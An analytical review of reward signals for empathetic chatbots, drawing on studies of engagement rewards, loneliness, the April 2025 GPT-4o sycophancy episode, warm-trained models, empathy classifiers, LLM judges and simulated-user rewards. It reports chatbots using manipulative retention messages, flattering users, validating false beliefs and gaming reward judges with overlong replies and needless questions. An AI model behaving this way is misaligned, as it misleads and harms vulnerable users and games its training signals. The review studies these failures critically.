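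However, even a small effect can influence a reward. Chai labels a reply 1, for engaging, if the user sends at least two more messages, and 0 otherwise. A neutral goodbye in this experiment drew so few messages that at least 88% of such replies would have earned a 0. The "one more thing" reply drew 3.6 messages on average and would have earned a 1 far more often. A reward model trained on these conversations would score the "one more thing" reply above the goodbye, even though nobody had instructed it to favor replies that keep users from leaving.

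Judging the chatbot over a longer period might correct this for the cruder tactics. People who read the replies that pleaded or refused to let the user go said they were much more likely to quit the app, so a developer who tracked return visits could notice the damage. But the "one more thing" reply didn't raise readers' intention to quit or to complain about the app to others, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. If people act on these intentions, rewarding retention would discourage the tactics that repel users but not the "one more thing" reply, which works best.

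### Four weeks with a chatbot

Longer conversations might still be good for people overall, whatever keeps them talking. A four-week randomised trial by a team from MIT and OpenAI bears on this (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The team randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

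None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any outcome. Loneliness didn't differ measurably between people given an engaging voice and those given a neutral one, and talking about personal matters had no measurable effect on it either. With equal groups of 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects. Because everyone in these conditions used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

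The finding that attracts more attention is that participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. Although the trial was randomised, this result is correlational, because participants decided for themselves how long to chat.

The difference matters because loneliness can cause heavy use. Suppose a chatbot helps everyone who talks to it. Ann starts the month at 70 on a 100-point loneliness scale, chats for an hour a day and ends at 62. Beth starts at 30, chats for ten minutes a day and ends at 28. Ann is still far lonelier than Beth at the end, although the chatbot reduced her loneliness by four times as many points. This is an example of reverse causation, in which the outcome, or something close to it, drives the supposed cause.

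Comparing changes instead of final scores would solve the problem for Ann and Beth, since Ann improved by 8 points and Beth by only 2. It fails when an event during the study affects both loneliness and use. If Ann's partner leaves her in the second week, she will probably become lonelier and chat more, and the extra chatting will look harmful even if it helped her. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

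### Companionship on Character.AI

People also use chatbots for different things, which total use doesn't show. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of the respondents, 237 also shared their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions of about 100 messages each.

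Much of this chatting was intimate. Emotional or social support came up in 80% of the sessions, romantic role-play in 68%, and role-play about dark or forbidden subjects in 31%. A typical user may therefore be seeking comfort, romance and entertainment in the same conversation, and a turn count doesn't distinguish among them. Users' own descriptions don't make their motives much clearer. Only 12% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

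Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions covering life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Their measure of intensity combines how often people use the app with how emotionally involved they are, so it is related to turn count but not the same as it. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall. But people whose main reason for using the app was companionship reported lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25), and the gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or confided in it more.

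This makes it hard to infer well-being from engagement, whether heavy use is taken as a good sign or a bad one. Two equally heavy users may fare in opposite ways, depending on what they want from the app. A developer who looked only at the average could be reassured by the positive overall relationship and miss that people who came for company, for whom empathy presumably matters most, fared worse the more involved they were.

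Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced the paper's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The headline suggests that companion use affects loneliness, but the survey measured use and well-being at a single point, so it can't establish which came first. People may turn to an app for company because they are already unhappy.

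The data partly support that explanation. In this sample, people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, and they confided in it more, but they did not use it more intensively. The common assumption that isolated people simply chat more may therefore be too crude.

### Which comes first

Following the same people over time helps to show whether chatbot companionship lowers well-being or unhappy people seek it out. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which is harder to explain by the users' initial unhappiness alone. A life event between the surveys could still have affected both their companionship with the chatbot and their well-being.

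*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had recently used a chatbot socially, such as for regular conversation or advice about their lives. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for these purposes four months later. Those whose social use had increased then felt more isolated in the following survey.

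Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, and chatbot use may make them lonelier, so the two could feed each other. The evidence is stronger for the first direction. Folk and Dunn found that people who were lonelier, or who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection, went on to use chatbots more. Greater use predicted later loneliness but not less social connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

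PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void* describes a study with similar findings. Students were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood, but those who often used chatbots socially did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) examined 3,201 conversations from a companion app and found, after checking by hand, that users expressed loneliness in about 5% of them. These conversations were more engaging than the rest, perhaps partly because a longer conversation has more messages in which a user might mention being lonely. But if lonely users do talk for longer, a developer who compares two groups of users by turn count may learn only which group is lonelier.

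Despite these doubts about heavy use, talking to a companion can help. De Freitas and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and that feeling heard drives the relief. In a week-long experiment from that research, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day. This is the most favourable evidence for companion chatbots here, and it supports the value of perceived empathy, which is very close to feeling heard. It does not support rewarding length, because the researchers fixed the length of the conversations in advance, so the benefit can't have come from a chatbot that kept people talking.

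It also covers only a week of limited use, while the worrying correlations come from people who decide for themselves when to stop. Both findings could be right if a short daily chat helps and several hours a day do not. The goodbye experiments suggest a way to test this, because they changed how long people stayed by changing only one message at the end of the conversation. For several months, a companion app could randomly give some users a plain goodbye and others a message meant to keep them talking, then ask both groups how lonely they were. Any difference would reflect that message and the extra turns it produced, not how lonely people were at the start.

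## Why good mood and approval reward agreement

A chatbot can also earn a high reward in a very short conversation by telling the user she is right. Suppose Nadia has told her brother not to bring his new girlfriend to their mother's birthday, and he has stopped answering her calls. She asks a chatbot whether she did the right thing. In reply A, the chatbot tells her she set a healthy boundary. In reply B, it says that his silence must hurt, but that he may feel she rejected someone he loves, and suggests calling him.

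Suppose, using invented numbers, that her next message scores 0.5 for mood after reply A and −0.3 after reply B, a difference of 0.8. Suppose B also makes a reconciliation 30 percentage points more likely, and a reconciliation is worth 5 on the same scale. B's expected benefit is then 1.5, almost twice the loss in mood. But the reconciliation happens days later, on the phone. If one reconciled user in 20 comes back to mention it, the company's logs capture only 0.075 of the 1.5, and A scores 0.725 higher than B. A reward that stops at the end of the session omits the 0.075 as well.

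Waiting longer before scoring the reply doesn't help much, because how Nadia and her brother get on next month also depends on him, their mother and everything else the chatbot has told her since. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, call this a credit-assignment problem: feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer periods, so training follows whatever signal is plentiful. Mood and thumbs-up ratings are plentiful and arrive within seconds of the reply.

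Rewarding good mood and approval predictably leads to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But the two signals don't always favour the same reply. A man who is furious with his boss may press thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees that the boss is a monster, but a sentiment reward would still penalise that reply if his messages stayed furious.

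### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

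OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, the candid reply scores 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26 higher overall. At 30%, it scores 0.02 lower, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal still scores the candid reply 0.4 higher.

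OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company didn't report a test that removed only the thumbs signal. The incident is therefore good evidence that a model trained partly on approval can become sycophantic without its developer noticing, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal was the main cause.

OpenAI's checks before launch also failed. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI gave its users'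 approval more weight than its testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They compared versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and usage patterns. The training had just rewarded thumbs-up, so a good result on that measure mostly confirmed that the training had worked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures on whether people came back more often, but an increase would also have seemed to favour the update.

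OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. These changes are sensible because they let a tester's judgement overrule good A/B results.

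OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice people come to regret. But long-term satisfaction is still the user's opinion of the chatbot. Nadia, for example, may never speak to her brother again and remain entirely satisfied that she was right.

### Training models to sound warm

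A developer might try to avoid these problems by training for an empathetic style instead of users' approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of such training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, making the replies sound warmer while keeping the facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

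The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 4.9 percentage points higher on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than the average on any of the four tests.)

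The gap also depended on what else was in the user's message. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence to the same questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of emotion (average) | 8.9 |
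| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The estimates come from several separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise for sad users is large enough to take seriously. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement. People look for comfort when they are sad, so the warm style reduced accuracy most in the situation it seems designed for.

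Ordinary side effects of retraining don't explain the errors well. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. The warm models gave worse answers in open-ended replies even though they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

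But the training combined several things and called them warmth. The rewriting instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*), required GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", reassure the user and validate their feelings. A model that learns to reassure everybody may well learn to reassure people about their mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty. Their models are also old, and large companies use more elaborate training. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

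### Advice about one's own quarrels

Most people who want comfort are asking about their lives, and those questions often lack the clear right answers that trivia questions have. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's agreement affects people in a conflict with someone else.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post about a quarrel in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or didn't, in a warm or a neutral tone. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to their 2025 preprint with the same title, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions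 as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

| Effect of agreement, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
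| Likelihood of using it again for such questions | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, these percentages come to about one point more certainty on a seven-point scale and half a point less willingness to make amends. Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

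The last four rows of the table are the kind of thing a developer measures. A company choosing between these two chatbots by rating, trust or intention to return would pick the sycophantic one, whichever of these it used. Asking users whether the advice was fair would not help much, because people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or unbiased about as often as people who had talked to the other one.

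The model's verdict affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm tone made no significant difference to either. This complicates the result on warm models, because warmth may lead a model to agree more, but agreement influences people just as much in a flat tone. People placed more moral trust in a model that agreed with them, but the gap was smaller when the reply was warm. This suggests that people forgive disagreement more readily when it is expressed kindly, although the effect was barely significant.

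The experiments compare a chatbot that always approves with one that always disapproves, with no neutral chatbot for comparison. Some of the difference may therefore come from people being told they had behaved badly, and some of the gap in ratings may just reflect a dislike of being scolded. In the live conflicts, nobody knows who was in the right, so someone who becomes less sure of herself after talking to a disapproving chatbot hasn't necessarily become more accurate. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, because other people had judged them first.

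Chatbots without special instructions lean towards approval. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum, chosen because the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers allowed only a one-word verdict, so tactful phrasing can't explain the figure.

### Mood in Claude's emotional conversations

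Anthropic has published two analyses of real conversations with its assistant, Claude, one about mood and one about approval. The first, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal, meaning that people wanted things like advice, coaching, counselling or company.

For conversations with at least six user messages, the researchers had a model rate the user's messages on a five-step scale from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), then subtracted the average rating of the first three from that of the last three. In conversations about coaching, counselling, companionship and advice, users' messages became slightly more positive on average.

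Anthropic wrote that the absence of clear negative spirals was reassuring, but that it couldn't claim lasting emotional benefits because it had measured only the language people used within single conversations. It also pointed out that people tend to describe a problem at the start and discuss it in more neutral words later, which alone would raise the sentiment score even if Claude's replies didn't help them. Its researchers told Axios, for *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), that the results were preliminary and that measuring "expressed sentiment" can be limited.

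The rise in mood also doesn't establish that Claude helped, because Claude pushed back against something the user had said or asked for in fewer than 10% of these conversations. Good comfort and easy agreement would both raise mood gently, so the average doesn't show which one caused the rise. The analysis also deliberately left out whether Claude was reinforcing delusions, and a user whose delusion Claude has just confirmed may sound delighted.

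### Approval before and after regret

The second analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers some of those cases. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. Some users asked Claude to confirm that people were persecuting them, and it did. Others had it decide whether their partner was "toxic", or write the full text of their messages to an ex.

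Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It most often came about through sycophantic validation.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, so a reward based on these ratings would have favoured them.

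Approval was well below average when the text showed that harm had probably occurred because users had acted on Claude's words in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Some wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The method accounts for part of this drop, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases. Even so, the same kind of advice can please people when they get it and upset them once they have used it, and users give most thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings before they use it.

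People who had adopted a false belief, by contrast, continued to rate their conversations more favourably than average. Approval fails most completely in these cases, because users who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to complain. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would account for a text message that a user later regretted sending, but not for a conspiracy theory that the user still believed.

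This evidence has limits too. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. A model did the classifying, and it mostly identified potential rather than actual harm.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained on more than users' approval would do better. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer that scored highest on a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of picked answers that were disempowering. This is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, but the reward model still offered no real protection against such replies.

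### Whether newer models flatter less

In its summary of this research, Anthropic wrote that sycophantic behaviour had been declining across model generations but had not disappeared. It gave no figures there, so it is hard to know how large the decline is.

The ratings data seem to show the opposite. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. More people may have brought personal problems to Claude, although the share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so that isn't the whole explanation. Or people may have had fewer plain mistakes to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the feedback. For reasons like these, the share could rise even if a model flattered less in any given conversation.

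Cheng and colleagues included GPT-5 in the tests they ran between March and August 2025, but their averages combine its results with those of much older models. None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how sycophantic those models are.

Users may also dislike progress toward a less flattering model. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold, and they cite a news report about people mourning GPT-4o after GPT-5 came out. A company that trains on approval would count the complaints about coldness against the less flattering model.

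### Telling comfort from flattery

Sometimes, however, empathy requires comfort. Ruth, the widow who mentioned her late husband's birthday, didn't need a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues themselves write that when someone is in acute crisis, safety and support should come before encouraging independent judgement, and that getting this order wrong could do harm. Many users are also right, and a chatbot that withheld agreement from them would be as inaccurate as one that agreed with everybody.

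This is a good objection to training chatbots to be disagreeable, but it doesn't justify using mood or approval as a reward, because both score comfort and flattery alike. Anderson and colleagues distinguish supporting a person's feelings from endorsing their beliefs or actions. A chatbot can safely tell Nadia "It must hurt that he won't answer" whoever caused the quarrel, but "You were right to keep her away" depends on facts it has heard from only one side. Ruth's chatbot comforted her without endorsing anything, while Tom's endorsed his poem as the best it had ever read, which was almost certainly false.

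A researcher could test this distinction by giving a chatbot Nadia's account of the quarrel and then, in a fresh conversation, her brother's account, written to sound just as upset. The chatbot should be about equally sympathetic in both conversations, but it shouldn't tell both people they did nothing wrong if one of them owes the other an apology. If it clears the person telling the story 80% of the time over many such quarrels, then in at least 60% of the quarrels it has cleared both people and flattered at least one of them.

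Ibrahim and colleagues ran roughly the reverse of this test, keeping the question fixed and making the user sad. When a user says she's sad, a chatbot that is comforting her should change its tone but not its answer. A cruder clue, for a single reply, is whether it mentions the other person in the story. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

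Neither the user's mood nor a thumbs-up can substitute for such a test, because two people in a conflict can each come away happy from their own conversation. Nadia and her brother could both log off feeling understood and press thumbs-up, then keep waiting for the other to call.

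## Rewards meant to measure empathy or benefit directly

Developers can try to reward empathy itself, or the benefit it is supposed to bring, instead of turn counts, mood or approval. Researchers have scored the empathy visible in a reply, trained chatbots using the feelings of simulated people as a reward, and proposed rewards based on how users are doing weeks later. These rewards need the same validity tests as turn counts.

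### Scoring the reply

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used scale designed for online forums where volunteers answer people in distress. A reply gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, for a total of 0 to 6. The examples are replies to someone who writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

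| Part of the scale | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: expressing warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: showing an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: asking about what the person hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

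A reply that only gives advice or facts gets 0. Eight trained crowdworkers labelled about 10,000 replies, and the researchers trained a classifier that matched the workers' labels 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the part of the scale and the forum.

This scale avoids the worst fault of a sentiment reward, because the score depends on the reply and not on the user's mood. A chatbot that asked Ruth about her late husband would score points for exploration even if she wept. The scale also shows that behavioural signals can move in opposite directions for the same kind of empathy. On the support app TalkLife, replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes from the person in distress than replies with none, but 47% more responses. A reward based on likes would therefore discourage those questions, while one based on turns would encourage them. Neither figure shows whether the questions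 helped, and any question invites a response.

The scale suits volunteers better than chatbots. In its example of a strong emotional reaction, the writer names their own feeling, and a strong interpretation can describe a similar experience, such as the writer's own anxiety attacks. A volunteer who writes these things may be telling the truth, but a chatbot trained on this scale would earn points for the kind of false claim XiaoIce made when it told a rejected man that someone had rejected it too.

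The classifier could usually recognise empathy from phrasing alone, so it might score "This must be terrifying" well as an answer to somebody who is bored. When Sharma and colleagues retrained it without the distressed person's message, its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. A stricter score that gives rare labels equal weight fell by up to 8 points, so the message did help. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a separate finding that models tend to ignore what the first speaker said.

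### An early system trained on the scale

The classifier became a reward a year later. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, built PARTNER, a system that doesn't chat but edits a volunteer's reply. At each step it takes the distressed person's post and two sentences of the reply, chooses where to insert or replace a sentence, and writes the new one. It can also choose to stop. Its reward is

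r = rₑ + 10r_f + 0.1r_c + 0.1r_m

Here rₑ is the rise in the reply's empathy score. The fluency term r_f is the typical probability that a general language model gives each word. The coherence term r_c is high when the new sentence fits the sentences around it, and r_m is high when the reply is specific to the post. Without terms like r_m, a system could earn rewards by adding "I understand how you feel" to every reply.

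PARTNER raised the empathy score by 1.64 points on average, 0.89 of which came from reinforcement learning. The next best system raised it by 1.21. But the same classifier produced both these scores and the reward, so the scores mostly show that the training worked. The replies also became slightly less varied during reinforcement learning, with the share of distinct word pairs falling from 0.42 to 0.38.

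The human evaluation is more informative. Six graduate students in clinical psychology judged PARTNER's replies more empathic than those of every rival system. They preferred rewrites by people with clinical training to PARTNER's about 80% to 90% of the time. So the reward agreed with expert opinion well enough for PARTNER to beat the other systems of 2021, but not to come close to a trained person.

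Nobody checked whether the people in distress felt better. They may not have, because the interpretations on this scale resemble the empathic reflections that Elliott and colleagues found virtually unrelated to success in therapy.

### Language models as judges

Developers can now ask a large language model to score the empathy in a reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 200 conversations. Experts, crowdworkers and language models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, including the three-part scale. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

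For the median question, agreement between two experts was 0.58. Agreement with the experts was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.33 for crowdworkers. Gemini's score is slightly inflated because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which varies less than any one expert's rating. Even so, Gemini did far better than crowdworkers, the kind of rater who supplied the labels for the three-part scale.

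Agreement depended heavily on the question. Experts agreed at 0.76 on explorations (whether a reply asked about someone's feelings) but at only 0.29 on interpretations (whether it showed an understanding of those feelings). Gemini agreed least with the experts, at 0.17, on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions, a fault that a developer would badly want to catch. Newer models may be better at this, but no judge can closely match experts on a question where the experts disagree with each other.

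A judge that rates ordinary replies accurately can still fail once a chatbot trains against it. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to talk like people, with a small language model as the judge, learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm details needlessly, ask superfluous questions and repeat recent turns word for word. Adding a reward based on length led to other tricks. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers considered too expensive to train against.

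These tricks are a particular problem for empathy because good listeners also restate what someone said and ask about it, so an empathy judge would have trouble telling the tricks from real empathy. The right amount of restating and asking also changes during a conversation. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding, and finally practical guidance, and criticises rewards that apply the same criteria at every turn. A chatbot rewarded for exploration at every turn has a reason to keep asking questions after the user wants a plan.

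Developers can also reintroduce engagement as a goal by combining rewards. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a learned reward for empathy to one for a "captivating, human-like conversational style". Because the total is a plain sum, a high style score can make up for a low empathy score.

### Whose rating counts

All these judges are evaluated against human ratings, which are also a proxy. In one of the four data sets, people had rated replies to their own troubles. For the median question, agreement with these recipients was only 0.11 for experts and 0.33 for crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would inflate their agreement. Another possibility is that experts judge how skilful a reply is, while recipients report how it felt. In either case, a model that matches the experts measures expressed empathy and is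 a poor measure of perceived empathy.

Recipients' ratings don't establish whether a reply is empathetic, because they depend on more than its text. Rubin and colleagues found that labeling a reply as AI-generated lowers its ratings, mainly when the reply stresses emotional sharing and care.

Such an effect can change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, reply A stresses shared feeling and reply B stresses understanding. Labeled as human-written, A gets 6.0 out of 7 and B gets 5.8. Labeled as AI-written, A gets 5.2 and B gets 5.6. If a company's raters think that people wrote the replies, its reward model will learn to score A higher, although users who know they are talking to a chatbot would find B more empathic. Raters should therefore see the label that users will see. Their ratings will then reflect their opinion of AI as well as of the reply.

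### Training on a simulated person's mood

Another approach is to use the mood of simulated people as the reward, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) did when they trained a chatbot in *RLVER*, using a simulator from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025).

The simulator is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, playing a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and an intention hidden from the chatbot. After each chatbot reply, the simulator reasons about how the person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the person's next message accordingly. The conversation ends when the person reaches their emotional goal, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

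Wang and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the most successful version, the model had to write out its thinking before each reply. Its average score on a test with simulated people rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

The paper calls this reward "verifiable", a word usually used for rewards in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer against a fact. A researcher can inspect the simulator's reasoning, but there is no fact about how an imaginary person feels. The best support for the score is its strong correlation with separate ratings on a relationship questionnaire that Barrett-Lennard helped to create (0.82) and with ratings of empathy in single messages (0.79). However, no real person received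 the replies.

Using a simulated person's mood as the reward avoids some of the problems of using a real person's. The simulator reports how the person feels, so polite thanks and sarcasm can't mislead a classifier. The developer can try many replies on the same simulated person, which separates the effect of the reply from the effect of who is chatting. Only the final score counts, so a question that makes someone sad for a while doesn't lower the reward if it helps later. And a simulated person who leaves in disgust gives the chatbot a low score, whereas a real one often leaves no feedback.

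This reward still has the problem of flattery. If Nadia were simulated, her brother would exist only in her account of him, and the reward would depend only on her feelings. During training, the chatbot began to use more praise and more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", while advice stayed rare. Their definition of deep empathy includes agreeing with the person's view, and their figures don't separate agreement from understanding. They did show that the better scores didn't come simply from longer replies, which rules out one form of reward hacking.

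The choice of simulated person also matters a lot. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with a more demanding simulated person, who revealed less about their feelings and accepted fewer of the chatbot's attempts to help. The best of these chatbots scored only 66.4 on the ordinary test. On a test with the demanding simulated person, it scored 44.7, while the chatbot trained with the easier one scored 59.6. Many real users are reserved, and reserved people seem to give a chatbot too little to learn from.

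### What happened under other judges

DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing, so part of the gain could be specific to that model. Later work suggests that much of it is real. Wei, Jiang and colleagues repeated the training on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026). The model's score with the simulated people rose from 53.9 to 72.0. Three human raters who didn't know which system they were rating gave the trained model 3.0 out of 4 for overall support, up from 2.3. The gain was much smaller with a different automated judge, from 2.39 to 2.49 out of 4.

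Wei and colleagues improved on this by varying how open, upset and trusting the simulated person was, and by training the chatbot more on the conditions where it succeeded about half the time. That raised the simulated score to 79.2 and the human rating to 3.5.

They also published a conversation that shows a failure of the original training. A simulated illustrator complains that her partner dismisses her work. The chatbot endorses her hostile view of him, the conflict gets worse, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The simulator did penalise flattery here, but training had still produced a chatbot that flattered users. This is a single example, chosen by researchers with a competing method, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

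*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulated person's relationship with the chatbot as well as their mood. The simulator tracks how upset the person is and how willing they are to trust the chatbot, both from 0 to 100. Each scenario defines a realistic good outcome, worth +1, and a clear failure, worth −1. Suppose anger starts at 80, with success at 40 and failure at 100, and trust starts at 20, with success at 50 and failure at 0. A chatbot that brings anger down to 60 is halfway to success and gets 0.5. If trust meanwhile drops to 10, halfway to failure, the chatbot gets −0.5 for trust, and the average is 0 because the lost trust cancels the credit for calming the person.

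Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nearly all comforted people well, but every one scored below zero when the user pushed it to cross a boundary, meaning that the simulated user ended up in a worse state than at the start. These scenarios matter because a chatbot sometimes has to refuse a person kindly. But the scoring formula doesn't measure whether the chatbot held the boundary, so giving in could raise the score unless the simulator's instructions prevent it.

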